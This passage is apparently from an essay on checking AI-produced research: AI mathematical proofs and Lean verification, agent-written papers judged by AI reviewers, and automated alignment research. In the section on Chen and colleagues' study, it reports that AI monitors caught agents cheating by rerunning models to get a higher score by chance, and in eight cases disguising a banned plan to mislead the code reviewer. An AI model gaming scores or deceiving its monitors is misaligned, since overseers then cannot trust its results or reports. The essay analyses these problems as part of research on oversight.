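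Other objections are much harder to check. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and being told that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Because a verdict like this doesn't identify the faulty step, a person would have to carry out the audit to check it.

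Even a precise objection is useful only to someone who can follow the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about earlier research-level proofs, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody had yet verified it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* article. If a critic flagged one of its lemmas as false, a referee might need weeks to learn the surrounding argument before confirming the error.

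Formal proof avoids some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, which rejects invalid steps even if no one has noticed them. But Lean checks only the formal version, and someone still has to check that it matches the paper.

The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, that OpenAI published in September with a Lean proof shows why this comparison matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen believes that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's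 argument is valid. The honesty study has a similar defect, because its valid statistics support a different claim from the one in the paper.

### Conceptual flaws in two papers by agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a shift in the data given to a tabular model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

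They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the main objections were not about bugs. McAleese and colleagues were right that such research involves a lot of programming, but a critic that had learned only to find bugs would have missed what was wrong with these papers.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors. Each agent could call on a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues compared its final reviews with those of the original authors:

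| Paper | Original author | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | How can a fixed list of words measure wordiness and not topic? |
| Tables | The failure of a few signals doesn't show that none can work | The failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
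| Tables | The paper adds little to earlier studies | The result largely confirms what people already expected |

The question about wordiness concerns the same kind of flaw as the one in the honesty study, a measure that may capture something other than what it is meant to. A general model with a reviewing prompt can therefore state at least some conceptual flaws. Before the runs, several of the researchers' collaborators predicted that AI reviews would criticize details but fail to assess novelty. The last row of the table suggests they were too pessimistic.

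The comparison used human reviews as the standard, so it can't show what human and model reviewers both missed. The original researchers also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so people and models may share assumptions that neither would question.

It also doesn't show that the AI reviewer can recognize good research. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. One way to check would be to have it review the papers the human researchers wrote on the same questions. If it rejected those just as firmly, its rejections would be weak evidence that a paper is bad.

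The agents failed most clearly at deciding which objections mattered. The AI reviews listed the most damaging criticisms among many minor ones, and the agents weighted them about equally. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, and the AI reviewer again rejected the drafts.

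A supervised critic might do better if its training data showed how much each objection threatens the main claim. OpenAI's labellers graded the severity of flaws in summaries, but grading flaws in research takes someone who understands the whole paper. The disagreement between the NeurIPS committees suggests that even experts would often grade the same flaw differently.

### Research whose outcome has a score

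In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported much better results on research with measurable outcomes. Their agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline).

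The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this value over several benchmarks, which keeps a method from scoring well by doing well on only some of them. For example, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

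People had to choose good measures beforehand, but they did not have to judge each method here. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false, which rules out the mistake in the honesty study. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark.

Their results partly answer the sceptical argument, because they show that a hidden benchmark can expose a bad measure even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A hidden benchmark would not help if every benchmark had the same defect. For example, three honesty tests would share a defect if none of them checked what the model believed.

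Chen and colleagues did use one weak measure. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction-following could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. The researchers noticed this themselves and warn that the check rules out only a collapse in ability.

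Code critics were useful in this project, as McAleese and colleagues had expected. Before training, one AI monitor checked each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a third monitor searched the agents' records, including their private reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

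In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. Such attempts make criticism harder because the author chooses words to get past the critic. None of the eight methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 39 cases also exclude any cheating the monitors missed.

Chen and colleagues caution that their success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

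### Flaws that nobody has labelled

People can't label flaws they don't recognize, but they can create conceptual flaws on purpose. For example, they could take a sound study of honesty, remove the questions asked without pressure and rewrite the text to match. They would then know which missing experiment a good critic should identify, just as the contractors knew which bugs CriticGPT should find. This only works for flaws somebody can think of.

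Researchers can also estimate how many flaws everyone has missed by comparing two independent reviewers. If people find h flaws, a critic finds c, and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = h × c ÷ b.

Suppose people and the critic each find 12 flaws in a set of papers, with eight in common. Together they have found 16, and the estimated total based on the overlap is 18, so about two remain. But if the papers also contain 12 flaws of kinds that neither detects, the true total is 30 and the estimate is still 18. A critic trained on human critiques is especially likely to miss the same kinds of flaws that people miss. A critic trained on experimental outcomes or formal proofs might make a better second reviewer, because its training depends less on what people notice.

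Later corrections provide another test. OpenAI's mathematics repository keeps a history of corrections and withdrawals, according to Techno-Science. Researchers could give the original manuscripts to a critic whose training data ends before October 2026, record its objections, and compare them with the errors mathematicians find over the following years. Running the critic's base model on the same manuscripts would show how much the critic training helped. The test would miss errors that nobody ever finds, but would include some that nobody knew about when OpenAI released the manuscripts.
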